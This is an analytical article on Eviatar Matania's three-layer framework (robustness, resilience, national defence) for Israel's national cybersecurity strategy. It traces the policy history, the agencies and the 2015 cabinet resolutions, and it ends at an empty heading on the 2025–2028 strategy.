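# Eviatar Matania's three-layer framework for national cybersecurity strategy

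## Who wrote the framework and what problem it answers

The three-layer framework divides the work of protecting a country's computers between the state and the organisations that own them. Its layers are robustness (the everyday protection an organisation builds up before any particular attack), resilience (containing an attack and recovering from it once someone has spotted it) and national defence (state-run campaigns against the most capable attackers). The state has a different job in each. Eviatar Matania, Lior Yoffe and Michael Mashkautsan published the framework in 2016 as "A Three-Layer Framework for a Comprehensive National Cyber-security Strategy" in *International Engagement on Cyber VI*, a special issue of the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs (volume 17, number 3, pages 77 to 84).

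Matania described the three layers in a July 2016 interview and a September conference talk, before the article was published. The CyberWire covered the talk in *Elements of a National Cyber Security Strategy*. The *Introduction* to the article's issue, by Lotrionte and Arend (2016), is dated 1 October 2016. In 2017 Matania's agency, the Israel National Cyber Directorate, made the three layers its official concept of operations in its *Israel national cybersecurity strategy*.

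When the article came out, Matania headed both the National Cyber Bureau, the policy body in the Israeli Prime Minister's Office, and the National Cyber Directorate, the umbrella body for the Bureau and a newer operational agency. A February 2015 government resolution made the head of the Bureau head of the Directorate as well. Matania had trained in physics and mathematics, taken a doctorate in judgment and decision-making, and worked on defence research before becoming the Bureau's founding head in January 2012. He left at the turn of 2018 and became a professor at Tel Aviv University.

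Yoffe was also an insider. According to Tel Aviv University's short profile, *Lior Yoffe*, he helped to found the Directorate, and at different times ran its strategy, its threat intelligence work and its cyber operations. So at least two of the three authors were officials arguing for a policy they were building. The article is therefore good evidence of what Israel's cyber agencies intended, but weak evidence that the policy worked.

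### Israeli policy from 1997 to 2012

Israel took a modest first step in 1997, when the government launched Tehila, a project to secure its offices' internet connection and host official websites safely, as the Israel National Cyber Bureau recounts in a history of its origins.

The larger step came on 11 December 2002 and concerned what specialists now call critical infrastructure, the systems whose failure would stop ordinary life, such as electricity, water, banking, telephones and transport. Tabansky (2020), in *Israel Defense Forces and National Cyber Defense*, traces the decision to the Ministry of Defense's research and development directorate, whose staff warned other branches of government that these civilian systems were vulnerable. The government asked the National Security Council for a plan, which led to Resolution 84/B. The resolution created the National Information Security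 Authority inside the Israel Security Agency, the country's internal security service (also called Shin Bet or Shabak).

The new authority closely supervised a short list of organisations. Each had to employ dedicated computer-security staff, who had to carry out the authority's professional instructions. Each organisation also had to share information with the authority and pay for its own protection, maintenance, backup, recovery and any equipment the authority demanded. The law provided for sanctions against executives who neglected their duties.

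The list was broad for its kind. Housen-Couriel (2017), in *National Cyber Security Organisation*, a study for NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, counts among the supervised bodies:

- government ministries, courts, prisons and the social security authority
- the Bank of Israel, other banks and the stock exchange
- gas, energy and water companies, and hospitals
- communications suppliers, including internet providers
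- the airline El Al, Israel Railways, the ports and selected defence industries

According to Tabansky, at the end of the 2000s the government and the defence sector protected themselves, the police handled only strictly criminal cases, and small and medium-sized businesses, non-governmental organisations and ordinary citizens were left "without cybersecurity". That phrase is too strong if taken literally, since a small firm could always buy antivirus software or hire a consultant, but no public body had a duty to warn it, advise it or help it after a break-in. Tabansky also lists dangers that nobody in government was addressing, including disruption of civil services, the accumulated cost of many small incidents in small firms, tampering with the computers inside cars and navigation devices, and attempts to damage public morale through social media.

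Tabansky is close to the policy's makers, having written a 2015 book on Israeli cybersecurity with Isaac Ben-Israel, who led the review described below. But the gap is hard to dispute, because the government kept acknowledging it for years. When Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced a new cyber authority in September 2014, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Govt to establish upgraded cyber security authority* that the new body would protect civilian cyberspace "and not only vital security facilities".

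The 2002 model would have worked badly if the state had lengthened the list to cover everybody. A shop or a charity cannot employ a security officer to carry out a regulator's instructions, and a single authority cannot supervise every business in the country. The existing supervisor also raised concerns. NIDS (2022), the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, describes the National Information Security Authority's operations as heavy-handed. Tabansky raises a different worry, that a security service that enters other people's networks to protect them might also use that access for its own intelligence work. Tabansky states that the Israel Security Agency never did so, but outsiders have little means of checking this. After Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013, suspicion alone was a good reason not to let an intelligence agency supervise cybersecurity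 across the whole civilian economy.

The push for something wider began in 2010. That July, researchers revealed Stuxnet, a malicious program that had wrecked machinery at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, and governments saw that code could destroy physical equipment. Tabansky says Stuxnet triggered what followed in Israel, but the Bureau's own history refers only to "the expansion of threats".

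In November 2010 Netanyahu ordered a review, the National Cyber Initiative, under Ben-Israel, a retired major general and professor who chaired the National Council for Research and Development. Ram Levi, a member of Ben-Israel's workshop at Tel Aviv University, coordinated it, according to the university's *Israel's Cyber Security Strategy*. About eighty people from the military, the ministries, universities and research institutes worked for six months in eight subcommittees, one of them classified. They had to work out how Israel could become one of the world's top five countries in cyber technology, what infrastructure that would take, and what arrangements would best deal with the risks. The main one of their twelve recommendations was to set up a national cyber bureau.

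The cabinet accepted them on 7 August 2011 in Resolution 3611, *Advancing National Cyberspace Capabilities* (Government of Israel, 2011). The resolution created the National Cyber Bureau as an advisory body whose head would report directly to the Prime Minister. The head's term was three years, with a possible extension of three more, and Matania served all six.

The Bureau had limited formal powers. It could decide which public body was responsible for a subject only if none was clearly responsible already or if several were failing to coordinate. If the head of an affected body objected, the disputed part of the decision was suspended until the Prime Minister or the cabinet ruled on it. The resolution did not apply to the "special bodies", meaning the army, the police, the Israel Security Agency, the foreign intelligence service Mossad and the security arm of the defence establishment,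 which would make their own arrangements with the Bureau.

An annex to the document required the head of the Bureau to propose, within 120 days of starting work, a comprehensive defensive concept for cyberspace to replace the one in Resolution 84/B. The three-layer framework appears to be the eventual response to that order, though it took far longer than 120 days. The deadline would have fallen in the spring of 2012, and around the end of the Bureau's first year, it still described itself as "working to formulate a national defense strategy".

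Whether Israel had a public strategy in the meantime depends on what counts as one. Tabansky treats Resolution 3611 as the national strategy, a statement of vision from which later policies followed. Housen-Couriel notes that as of late 2016 the Bureau had published no unified document setting out its policy. On the second reading, which fits the resolution's requirement for a further concept, the Georgetown article appeared while Israel was carrying out a strategy it had not yet published in full.

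### The agencies

Several Israeli bodies with similar names come up repeatedly from here on, and translators do not always agree on what to call them.

- The National Cyber Bureau made policy and promoted research, training and industry from January 2012.
- The National Cyber Security Authority was the civilian operational agency. The cabinet approved it in February 2015 and it began work in April 2016. Some writers translate its name as National Cyber Defense Authority, as Even, Siman-Tov and Siboni (2016) do in *Structuring Israel's Cyber Defense*.
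- The National Cyber Directorate was at first the umbrella over the Bureau and the Authority. Since 2018 it has been a single merged agency.
- A CERT is a national emergency response team that receives reports of attacks, shares warnings and helps victims. Israel's belonged to the Authority, and any civilian could contact it.
- The Israel Security Agency ran the 2002 arrangement. It kept some of that role afterwards: NIDS lists the main telephone, cable and submarine-cable operators among the companies that it still regulated in 2022.
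- The army, the intelligence services and the police deal with whoever is behind an attack. The police set up their own cyber division in 2012.

### The problem as Matania put it

Matania explained the reasoning behind the framework in a July 2016 interview with Barbara Opall-Rome, the Israel bureau chief of Defense News. He said most cybersecurity planners concentrate on the threat. They ask who the enemy is, what new technologies will appear in the next two or three years, and how to defend critical infrastructure. He thought these questions were important but "couldn't lead us toward a new strategy". The Bureau also couldn't borrow the usual national security ideas, which center on sovereignty, jurisdiction and threats.

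This claim is too strong if taken literally, because Israel's 2002 policy came directly out of the third question and was a working policy with staff, duties and penalties. The claim holds only if the emphasis is on the word "new". Asking how to defend critical infrastructure produces a list of installations to defend, and a better answer only improves that list. It doesn't help organisations such as a dentist's surgery or a mid-sized exporter, which the 2002 arrangement had missed.

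The question about the enemy also fails because, as Matania said later in the same interview, defenders often do not know who is attacking them. A missile has a launch site, but an intrusion may come through hijacked computers in several countries, and tracing it can take far longer than the damage does. If the response depends on whether the culprit is a criminal gang, a terrorist group or a state, nobody can respond until someone works out which it is. Matania's solution was to separate the attack from the attacker. The civilian agency stops the attack, whoever is behind it, while the army and the intelligence services pursue the attacker.

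To defend a country, an army needs a line where it can stand between citizens and the enemy. Matania held that cyberspace has no such line, describing it as a "borderless domain" of computer systems, networks and the connections between them. Resolution 3611 similarly defines cyberspace as machines, networks, programs, data and the people who use them, with no reference to geography. Hostile traffic can reach a company's server from anywhere without passing a state-controlled checkpoint.

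One objection is that Israel does have something like a digital border, which a government could in principle guard. Housen-Couriel notes that the country has relatively few land connections to the internet and that, apart from satellites, three undersea cables link it to the outside world.

Matania's second premise answers this objection and is more important to his argument than the first. No single technological or operational solution, he said, can tell good communications from bad. A malicious message can look like an ordinary invoice, and a stolen password works like a legitimate one. Context often gives an intrusion away, as when an accounts clerk logs in at three in the morning to copy the engineering files, but only the organisation concerned knows what is normal on its own network. A guard at the cable would see all the traffic without knowing enough about each organisation to recognise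 many of the attacks. The guard would also be reading the whole country's correspondence, which few Israelis would have welcomed after Snowden. The interview does not cover privacy, but *Structuring the national cyber defence* (Matania, Yoffe and Goldstein, 2017) treats the protection of core civil rights as part of the problem that national structures have to solve.

If the state can neither hold a border nor filter the traffic, defence has to happen where the traffic arrives. Matania therefore concluded that organisations "essentially constitute our nation's digital frontier". Private owners hold most of this frontier and pay for its upkeep, while running businesses, such as banks and factories, that have nothing to do with national security. Matania accepted this, and said the aim was an approach to managing networks that lets organisations carry out their own missions.

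Matania's general views on government supported the same approach. In a talk at a September 2017 symposium, printed in *Israel*, a brief from George Washington University's Center for Cyber & Homeland Security, he recalled that the Prime Minister had instructed him in January 2012 to make Israel one of the world's leading cyber powers. He said he approached the task with two earlier successes in mind. One was Yozma, a 1990s programme in which the state shared the risk of new venture capital funds and left the profits to the investors. The other was water, where the state offered 25-year contracts to companies that built desalination plants. Matania concluded from both that a government should find out what the market fails to supply, provide that, and otherwise keep out. As an example of keeping out, he said that Israel had "almost no regulations" in cyber. That is hard to reconcile with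 the 2002 arrangement, under which executives of supervised companies faced penalties, but it is a fair description for the thousands of firms outside that arrangement.

Those firms were the hard case because the state could not defend them from outside, did not want to run their networks, and could not leave them to face a foreign intelligence service alone. So the Bureau had to work out how much an organisation can reasonably do for itself, and when in an attack the state has to take over.

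## The three layers and the argument for them

Officials at the Bureau had raised this question during its first year in an essay for Israel Defense, *The challenges and opportunities of national cyber defense*. Rami Efrati, a senior Bureau official, wrote it with Lior Yafeh, apparently the Lior Yoffe who later co-wrote the framework. They began with Israel's airspace, where the air force alone is responsible for stopping hostile aircraft, whether fighters or hijacked airliners and whether their targets are military or civilian. Nobody had that sole responsibility in cyberspace. Efrati and Yafeh doubted that the army could take it on, because defending civilian networks would require an "invasion" of domestic organisations. Intelligence agencies could do part of the job, but that would leave out regulation and public awareness.

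Efrati and Yafeh also compared the problem with physical safety. The state looks after security in public places but expects people and businesses to have secure rooms, bars and fire extinguishers. The two asked what the equivalent was for computers, but left the question open. They did not think a state should hack into a citizen's computer to improve its defences, yet they could not see how to protect a network when the machines at its edges are already infected.

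Under the three-layer framework, the state does more as the danger grows. The Georgetown article is not freely available online, but most of the reasoning is in Matania's July 2016 interview, and the formal definitions are in the Directorate's 2017 brief. Israel's newer national strategy keeps the layers in an updated form, according to *Analysis and Recommendations for Israel’s New National Cyber Strategy*, a commentary from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank.

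### Robustness

The Israel National Cyber Directorate defines robustness as the ability of organisations to keep operating despite routine cyber threats "by repelling and preventing most of the attacks". To achieve this, an organisation assesses its risks, sets rules for its staff and installs technical protections. Matania told Opall-Rome that this work goes on "regardless of whether you are attacked or not". For example, a firm might update its software promptly, keep backups and limit who can open the payroll files.

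The organisation is responsible for all this, and the state tries to raise the general standard. According to the Directorate's brief, the state does so through guidance, regulation and incentives, by regulating the market for security products and services, and by holding government offices to a high standard as an example to others. The brief also includes the regulation of critical infrastructure in the robustness layer, so the 2002 arrangement, which had been nearly all of Israel's civilian policy, became one part of that layer.

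Matania explained robustness by comparing it with health. People are well most of the time because they wash their hands and get vaccinated. The government supplies clean water, electricity for refrigeration, advice and encouragement, but people have to use them. The comparison also works well for how one organisation's security affects others. An infected company can pass malicious code to its customers, just as an unvaccinated person can pass on measles, but a company deciding how much to spend on security will tend to ignore the benefit to others. This gives the state a reason to push for more protection than each firm would buy for itself.

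The analogy with disease works less well for the attacker. Human attackers routinely study their targets and look for the unprotected ones, which a virus does not do. When most firms improve their defences, attackers can concentrate on those that have not. A disease can die out once enough people are immune, but there is no reason to expect the same of fraud or espionage.

### Resilience

The Directorate defines resilience as the systematic ability to confront attacks "before, during, and after incidents", to stop them spreading and to reduce their cumulative damage to the nation. The same document calls this layer "event-driven by definition", which is consistent with acting before an incident if the triggering event can happen to someone else. A break-in at one bank, for example, is a warning to other banks. Matania counted the discovery of a weakness, as well as an attack, as a trigger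 for this layer.

The tools are information-sharing, analysis of the attack, ways to contain it and a plan for recovery. The victim still runs its own network, and the state helps through the CERT. In Matania's health comparison, the state's role at this layer is to provide the hospitals, the health maintenance organisations (which insure and treat their members) and the disease control centres.

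Matania went further and said that "only governments can provide national mitigation capacity". The CyberWire reported him saying at the September talk that "companies can't stand on their own". This claim is too strong for the technical work of cleaning up after an intrusion, which private security firms do every day, but it is more convincing for putting together a national picture. Efrati and Yafeh had explained in Israel Defense why this is hard. Every organisation had built its defences differently, with some monitoring their systems constantly, some keeping them offline and some using servers abroad. Sharing information was the best defence because attackers could repeat the same attack against many organisations, but business rivals were reluctant to share it. Intelligence services had warnings to pass on but feared exposing their sources. A public body can collect reports from competitors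 and pass on warnings without saying where they came from, and few private companies could do both.

The hospital comparison is weak here because a patient normally gains by seeing a doctor. A company that reports a break-in may get help, but it may also expect lost customers, a lawsuit or a penalty. The Directorate described its new Authority as both "a primary cyber regulator" and the centre for managing incidents, so a company calling for help was calling a body that might regulate it. If companies keep quiet for these reasons, the state learns less about attacks and can send fewer warnings to others.

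### National defence

National defence deals with severe threats from "determined, resource-rich attackers who pose serious danger to the nation". Matania called these "high-end campaigns and campaigners". A campaign here is a sustained effort, often against many targets, and it may still defeat an organisation that has good protection and good help with recovery. The state leads this layer by managing the defence across the civilian sector, coordinating the agencies involved and keeping an up-to-date assessment of the national situation.

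The Directorate's brief divides this layer into a defensive effort to contain the attack and its effects, and "active efforts to confront the sources of the threats". At the talk, Matania described its purposes as mitigation, deterrence and retaliation. The central civilian authority handles mitigation. The state may call on the military for retaliation and on law enforcement for criminal investigation and counter-terrorism.

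Matania did not extend the health comparison to this layer, and it would be hard to do so because medicine has no equivalent of retaliation. Netanyahu preferred the image of a digital Iron Dome, after the Israeli system that shoots down incoming rockets. When Opall-Rome raised it, Matania matched robustness to the shelters and civil defence rules that protect people on the ground, and resilience to the interceptors. He added that a further layer belonged to the military and the intelligence agencies, and conceded that the comparison was "not an exact analogy".

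The comparison with Iron Dome is a poor fit in several ways. An interceptor stops a rocket before it lands, while resilience often begins after an intruder has been inside a network for weeks. The people under a rocket's path don't have to do anything for the interceptor to work, but a company has to notice an intrusion, report it and let someone examine its systems. Iron Dome also stands between the launcher and the city, and Matania's main argument was that cyberspace has no such position between attacker and target. The image suits a prime minister who wants to reassure the public, but it suggests that the state can do the defending while everyone else carries on as before, whereas Matania's plan gave much of the work to organisations.

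### Deciding which layer applies

The brief includes a chart of how the state should act. The vertical axis is the level of risk to the nation. The horizontal axis is the context in which the state acts, which depends on how much anyone knows about the threat. When nobody has identified a particular threat, the state can only work on robustness. Resilience applies once there is an incident that does not look immediately grave. A clearly severe threat calls for national defence.

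The Directorate describes resilience as a first response to incidents that pose no immediate and severe threat. Some of these will do damage only as they accumulate. Others turn out to need a national defence response "as the understanding of the threat evolves". An incident can therefore move from resilience to national defence because investigators have learned more, even if the intruder has done nothing new.

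This is realistic, but it leaves the state slow to respond to the attackers it has most reason to fear. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into a company will usually try to hide its identity. The intrusion may seem minor for months, and while it does, the case stays in the resilience layer. It moves up to the next layer only if somebody compares it with other minor cases and sees a pattern.

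That is a good reason to have the same people working in both layers, which is how Matania arranged it. He said that the CERT "anchors the central layer of resilience" and that "through the CERT, we manage the third layer of defense". The same team therefore goes from helping a victim to taking part in a state-led campaign, without having to hand the case to another agency during an emergency.

The drawback is that the point at which helping a victim becomes a national operation is vague. Matania spoke of the head of the Authority seeing "a big campaign; a mega event". Neither he nor the Directorate gave a threshold, such as a number of victims, an amount of damage or a list of essential services. Without one, a company cannot easily tell when it has become part of a national operation. However, a threshold would be easy to get wrong, and attackers could try to stay below it.

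### The attack and the attacker

In national defence, Matania divides the work between agencies. The Authority stops the attack, while the army and the intelligence services pursue the attacker. Matania had a military liaison and liaisons to the intelligence organisations to keep the agencies in touch.

At the September talk he gave a second reason for the division, besides the difficulty of identifying attackers. He said that threats shift and that it is "unhelpful to think in terms of actors". A country can retaliate against those who attack it repeatedly, but it should not build its defences around any one of them.

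The division also affects where the civilian agency should sit. Matania argued that a cyber authority under an interior ministry concentrates on crime and regulation, while under a national security body "use of force tends to prevail". He wanted it under the Prime Minister, who has to care about both sets of concerns. In their 2017 article, Matania and colleagues argued that most countries had already gone through three phases in organising their cybersecurity and should next create a Central Cyber Authority, a single civilian body with its own operational capabilities. They also set out how it should relate to regulators, law enforcement and the intelligence community, each of which would keep a role.

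This division is in tension with the definition of national defence. The Directorate reserves that layer for determined attackers with large resources, so someone has to assess the attacker before the state can decide that the layer applies. The two ideas are compatible if investigators judge the attacker's ability from the attack itself. Custom-built tools, patience and dozens of simultaneous victims all suggest a serious opponent, even if its identity is unknown.

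A harder problem is that the two missions can conflict. A company wants the intruder out today, but an intelligence service may prefer to watch the intruder for another month, and the police may want the company to preserve machines it would like to wipe. Liaison officers can pass on these requests, but someone still has to choose between them. Knowing the attacker can also help the defence, because investigators who recognise a group they have met before know which tools to look for and which other companies it is likely to have entered. Matania's advice not to concentrate on any one actor is sound for robustness, where a firm has to be ready for anyone, but less convincing in the middle of a campaign.

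Still, the division has a practical advantage. A company may be more willing to give network access to a civilian agency that works mainly in the open, even one with regulatory powers, than to an intelligence service.

### An invented attack on a supplier

In this invented example, a firm with 300 employees makes control equipment for water utilities. It is too small to be on the 2002 list of supervised organisations, although the utilities it supplies might be.

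An attacker sends a firm's staff forty messages with malicious attachments. The mail filter stops most of them, and employees with some training delete the rest. The attacker then tries stolen passwords, but nearly all of them fail because the firm requires a second login code. These defenses all belong to the robustness layer. The state contributed earlier by issuing guidance that persuaded the firm to require the codes. But a maintenance contractor has an old account that doesn't require a code, and the attacker gets in through it.

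Nine days later an administrator finds an unfamiliar program on the server that holds customers' technical drawings. The firm calls the CERT, and the resilience layer begins. Analysts find that the program is sending data to an address abroad. They help the firm disconnect the server and restore it from a backup, and they send the address to other companies without naming the victim. As far as anyone knows, this is an ordinary theft of designs from a mid-sized business.

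Within a week, six other companies, all suppliers to water utilities, find the same address in their records. At two of them, the intruder has tampered with software updates that were about to go out to customers. The Authority now treats the intrusions as one campaign, and national defence begins. The Authority asks every water utility to stop installing updates, and has all seven companies remove the intruder on the same night so that it doesn't learn from one removal that the others are coming. The intelligence services try to identify the intruder. The utilities need the same protection whoever it is, but the police will want the case if it is a gang planning extortion, and the government may consider retaliation if it is a foreign state.

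The first company's case became a national one that week because the CERT could compare it with reports from six others, not because anything got worse at the company itself. If the company had wiped its server and told nobody, the tampered updates might have gone out.

### The 95 percent claim

Matania told Opall-Rome that robustness and resilience, if built "in the right way", would "mitigate 95 percent of threats", leaving the other 5 percent to national defence. He gave no data for the 95 percent figure. The CyberWire's report of his talk two months later has only "most attacks", and the official brief of 2017 contains no figure. The number is best read as an experienced official's shorthand for "nearly all".

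The claim would be hard to test in any case. Nobody has a full count of attacks, because organisations don't record everything they block and can't count the intrusions they never find. The result would also depend on what counts as a threat. A cheap firewall might stop more than 95 percent of threats if every automated probe of a company's network counts, but stopping 95 percent of targeted break-in attempts by skilled people would be a remarkable achievement. The condition "in the right way" also makes the claim hard to disprove, since anyone can blame a bad result on how the country built the layers.

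Some invented numbers show how the layers depend on each other. Suppose a country faces 1,000 attacks. If robustness stops 80 percent, 200 get through. If resilience contains 75 percent of those, 50 remain, which is Matania's 5 percent. In general, if robustness stops a share *r* of attacks and resilience contains a share *s* of the rest, (1 − *r*) × (1 − *s*) of the attacks remain.

Now suppose robustness falls to 60 percent. Then 400 attacks get through, resilience contains 300, and 100 remain, or 10 percent of the total. The load on national defence has doubled, although resilience works as well as before. This is the best argument for the state to care about routine matters such as software updates at companies it has no contact with.

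The load on national defence doubles only if resilience still contains 75 percent of attacks when it has twice as many to handle. If the CERT has staff to contain only 150, then 250 remain, five times the original number. But the additional attacks that get through weaker defences may be fairly simple ones that the CERT could contain more easily, in which case the load would less than double. The calculation also counts every remaining attack as a matter for national defence, though many would not be, since an attack such as the extortion of a small firm does not endanger the nation even if the CERT fails to contain it.

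The share of attacks stopped can also differ from the share of harm prevented. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 950 of the 1,000 attacks would each cost their victims 10,000 shekels, and the other 50 would each cost 10 million. The 950 would cost 9.5 million shekels in total, and the 50 would cost 500 million. If robustness and resilience stopped only the 950, they would stop 95 percent of the attacks but prevent less than 2 percent of the harm. Real figures would differ, but the share of harm prevented would probably still be smaller than the share of attacks stopped, because attackers who get past two layers tend to be more capable and often have larger aims.

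The first two layers still matter. The Directorate's brief repeatedly mentions cumulative damage, and thousands of small losses can add up to a large one. Robustness and resilience also keep ordinary cases from reaching the few specialists who can deal with a major campaign. Here the number of cases left over matters more than the exact percentage, and in July 2016 Matania's organisation still had only "dozens of people".

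## How Israel's government put the layers into practice

Matania's organisation was still that small in July 2016 because its operational half, the National Cyber Security Authority, had opened only in April. The cabinet had approved the Authority fourteen months before that, so the Georgetown article cannot have brought it about. The main dates are:

- 15 February 2015: the cabinet adopts Resolution 2443, on regulation and the government's own security, and Resolution 2444, which creates the Authority.
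- April 2016: the Authority starts work.
- October 2016: the Georgetown article appears.
- 2017: Matania, Yoffe and Tal Goldstein publish their case for a Central Cyber Authority.
- September 2017: the Directorate publishes its strategy brief, with the three layers as official policy.
- 17 December 2017: the cabinet merges the Bureau and the Authority.
- February 2025: the Directorate publishes a new strategy for 2025–2028.

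The ideas may still have come before the decisions. In its 2017 brief, the Israel National Cyber Directorate stated that the two resolutions "reflected the major recommendations of the national cyber security strategy", which the Bureau had developed. The agency was describing its own influence, two and a half years after the resolutions. Shimazu (2022), in *The Cyber Defense Organizations Protecting Israel's Critical Infrastructure and Related Challenges*, gives more weight to a dispute between agencies. In this account, the Bureau could not change how Israel protected critical infrastructure because other bodies disagreed with it. Netanyahu then asked Isaac Ben-Israel for a solution, and Ben-Israel's recommendations became the basis of the resolutions. Both accounts could be true, since the Bureau may have defined the tasks and Ben-Israel may have settled who would carry them out.

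Neither resolution mentions three layers. The test is whether their contents fit the framework anyway.

### Resolution 2443: standards, guidance and the security market

Resolution 2443, the Government of Israel's *Advancing National Regulation and Governmental Leadership in Cyber Security* (2015), deals almost entirely with robustness. Its main decision was to strengthen the economy's existing regulators rather than create new ones. Each ministry that regulates organisations exposed to cyber threats had to set up a unit to give those organisations professional guidance. Where several ministries shared a sector, the head of the Bureau would choose the lead ministry.

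Relying on existing regulators suited a cabinet that had passed a resolution on reducing the regulatory burden four months earlier. A banking supervisor also knows how banks work, and banks already pay attention to it. But protection then depends on how strong each regulator is, and some firms have no close regulator. For those firms, the cybersecurity resolution offered mainly incentives, and the Ministry of Economy had 120 days to bring the cabinet a plan.

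Some regulators moved quickly. Housen-Couriel lists a Ministry of Health directive on digital health data dated 15 February 2015, the day of the vote, and a Bank of Israel directive on cyber defence dated four weeks later. The Supervisor of Capital Markets followed with a directive on cyber risk in August 2016. The first two directives must have been in preparation before the cabinet met, so the resolution partly endorsed what regulators were already doing.

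The resolution also covered the companies and people who sell security. A small firm usually can't tell a good consultant from a bad one, and guidance doesn't help much if the firm hires a bad one to follow it. A new unit inside the Authority was to regulate professionals, services and products, and the Bureau was to look into setting up a laboratory to test products. In December 2015 the Bureau published a policy for five professions, including penetration testers (who attack a client's systems to find weaknesses) and forensics specialists. According to Housen-Couriel, the policy provided for periodic re-testing and a national list of qualified people, and was due to be fully implemented by 2021.

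The government's own offices received the most exact orders:

- At least 8 percent of each office's computing budget had to go to cybersecurity. An office could go down to 6 percent if it explained why to a steering committee.
- Headquarters and regional offices had two years, with a possible third, to meet the Israeli version of ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.
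- Each office had to appoint a cybersecurity administrator working under its director general.
- Everyone working on cybersecurity in government had to meet professional requirements within five years.

An auditor can check these duties, unlike most of the 2017 brief, but they measure only effort. An office can spend 8 percent on the wrong products, and a certificate shows that it has a system for managing risk, not that the system keeps intruders out.

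A new unit called YAHAV was to guide all these offices and make sure they complied. The resolution gave it four posts for 2015 and three for 2016, with a budget of 1.5 million shekels in the first year. That is a very small staff for all of civilian government, even with outside consultants helping the offices with the standard.

### Resolution 2444: the Authority

Resolution 2444, the Government of Israel's *Advancing the National Preparedness for Cyber Security* (2015), is the better evidence that the Bureau had the framework in mind by early 2015. The first three tasks it gave the Authority match the three layers in reverse order. The first, national defence, was to run "all the operational defensive efforts in cyberspace at the national level". The second, resilience, was to operate a CERT that helps organisations with incidents and shares information among them. The third, robustness,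 was to prepare the whole market through training, regulation, standards and incentives.

The layers' names were not yet fixed, at least in the official English translation. The cabinet called that last task building "cyber resilience", a term the Directorate later reserved for the layer above. But the division of labour was already in place more than a year before Matania explained it to Opall-Rome.

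The resolution made the head of the Authority fully responsible for its operations, but Matania, as head of the Directorate, approved its work plans. The Prime Minister would choose an advisory committee of up to five people, which would make the basic policy decisions about the Authority.

The cabinet gave the new civilian Authority three years from its opening to take over the protection of critical computer systems from the Israel Security Agency. Shimazu reports that the transfer was complete in 2016, well ahead of that limit, though the Agency kept responsibility for telecommunications operators. The cabinet also specified that its resolution gave neither the Authority nor the Bureau power over matters that the law assigns to the Agency.

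A planned national system for early warning and analysis of attacks raised privacy questions because it would have to collect information from other people's networks. The Bureau had 90 days to propose what information to collect and how to protect and share it, and the Attorney General had to approve the proposals. The cabinet also wanted a draft cybersecurity law within six months, but ministries were still arguing over the law in June 2025, The Jerusalem Post reported.

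The public text gives the least detail on national defence, the third layer. A secret annex sets out the budget, the staffing, and how the army and intelligence services work with the Authority. Outsiders can compare the first two layers with published orders, but for the third they know little more than the general task and that the head of the Authority leads a coordinating forum.

### The Authority's functions by layer

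In September 2017 the Directorate published a table of what the Authority did at each layer. The first two columns below follow that table, and the third gives the closest provision in the 2015 resolutions.

| Layer | Function of the Authority (2017) | Closest provision (February 2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Regulating critical infrastructure | Transfer of critical systems from the Israel Security Agency (2444) |
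| Robustness | Security guidance, mainly through sector regulators | Guidance units in ministries (2443) |
| Robustness | Regulating the cybersecurity market | Market unit inside the Authority (2443) |
| Robustness | National knowledge hub | A national cybersecurity doctrine (2444) |
| Resilience | Nationwide information-sharing | The CERT (2444) |
| Resilience | Help for organisations under attack | The CERT (2444) |
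| Resilience | Identifying and investigating attacks | Early-warning and analysis system (2444) |
| Resilience | Support for sector security centres | Government security centre inside the CERT (2443) |
| National defence | Managing defensive campaigns in the civilian sector | National operational defence (2444) |
| National defence | Coordination between agencies | Forum with the defence community (2444) |
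| National defence | National situation assessment | Continuous situation assessment (2444) |

The match is close except perhaps for the knowledge hub, so the brief added almost no new work in 2017. It sorted existing work into layers and gave a reason for the sorting, which is useful to an official who has to explain to a bank why one agency both inspects it and offers to help. Showing that the framework guided policy in a stronger sense would require a decision that officials would have made differently without it, and the published record has no clear case of one.

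The sector centres are the most practical addition to the general scheme. The CERT works with companies directly and through these centres, which the Israel National Cyber Directorate placed inside it. Resolution 2443 had ordered a centre for government that would use the CERT's technology and have staff to handle ministries' incidents. Ministries had to report attacks, weaknesses and malicious software to it. The arrangement fits Matania's point that only people who know a network can tell what is normal on it. A team that works with hospitals every day will notice an odd connection to a scanner sooner than a general help desk would. Keeping the teams together in the CERT also makes it easier to spot the same attacker in a hospital and a ministry.

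Sharing information between competitors raised a legal problem as well as a commercial one, because competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other. Housen-Couriel notes that in February 2017 the Antitrust Authority circulated draft guidance on sharing cybersecurity information, two years after the cabinet had assigned such sharing to the CERT.

The terms spread to the Directorate's other work. Its *National Cyber Concept for Crisis Preparedness and Management* presents planning for a cyber crisis as part of building "national cyber robustness and resilience".

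### The Central Cyber Authority and the merger

In *Structuring the national cyber defence*, Matania and colleagues drew on Israel's arrangement to recommend that states create a Central Cyber Authority. They argue that states built their institutions for conventional threats and have adapted them to cyberspace in three phases, but that the present arrangements have reached their limits. The new authority would defend the national cyberspace and lead the country's cybersecurity efforts.

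Israel's history since 2002 easily fits an account of development in stages. But Israel had already built the agency when the article recommended it, and an account written by people at the latest stage tends to make that stage look like the final one. Other countries centralised differently. Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre in October 2016 as part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, an arrangement close to the one Israel was leaving.

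Matania wanted the agency under the Prime Minister so that neither crime and regulation nor the use of force would dominate its work. The argument is sensible but incomplete, because the Israel Security Agency and Mossad also report to the Prime Minister. The placement gave the Authority equal rank with them and a single person who could settle their disputes. It also left the Authority dependent on how much the Prime Minister cared about cybersecurity. Netanyahu evidently did care. In *Cabinet approves establishment of National Cyber Authority* (2015), the Israel Prime Minister's Office quoted him calling cyber a threat that "can paralyze nations".

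The 2015 structure did not quite match the article's model, because it kept policy and operations in two separate units. On 17 December 2017 the cabinet merged them, making the Directorate one agency responsible for policy, technology and day-to-day defence. Shimazu adds that parliament gave the merger a legal basis on 27 December 2018. The merged agency looks much more like a Central Cyber Authority than the two units did. The merger is the best candidate for a case where the article's ideas came before the policy, but Resolution 2444 had already scheduled a review of the Directorate's structure for the end of 2017, so a change was likely around then even without the article.

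The merger made the brief's chapter on the Authority outdated within three months. The Authority's functions passed to the Directorate, but the layers did not need changing because they describe kinds of work rather than departments.

### The strategy for 2025–2028

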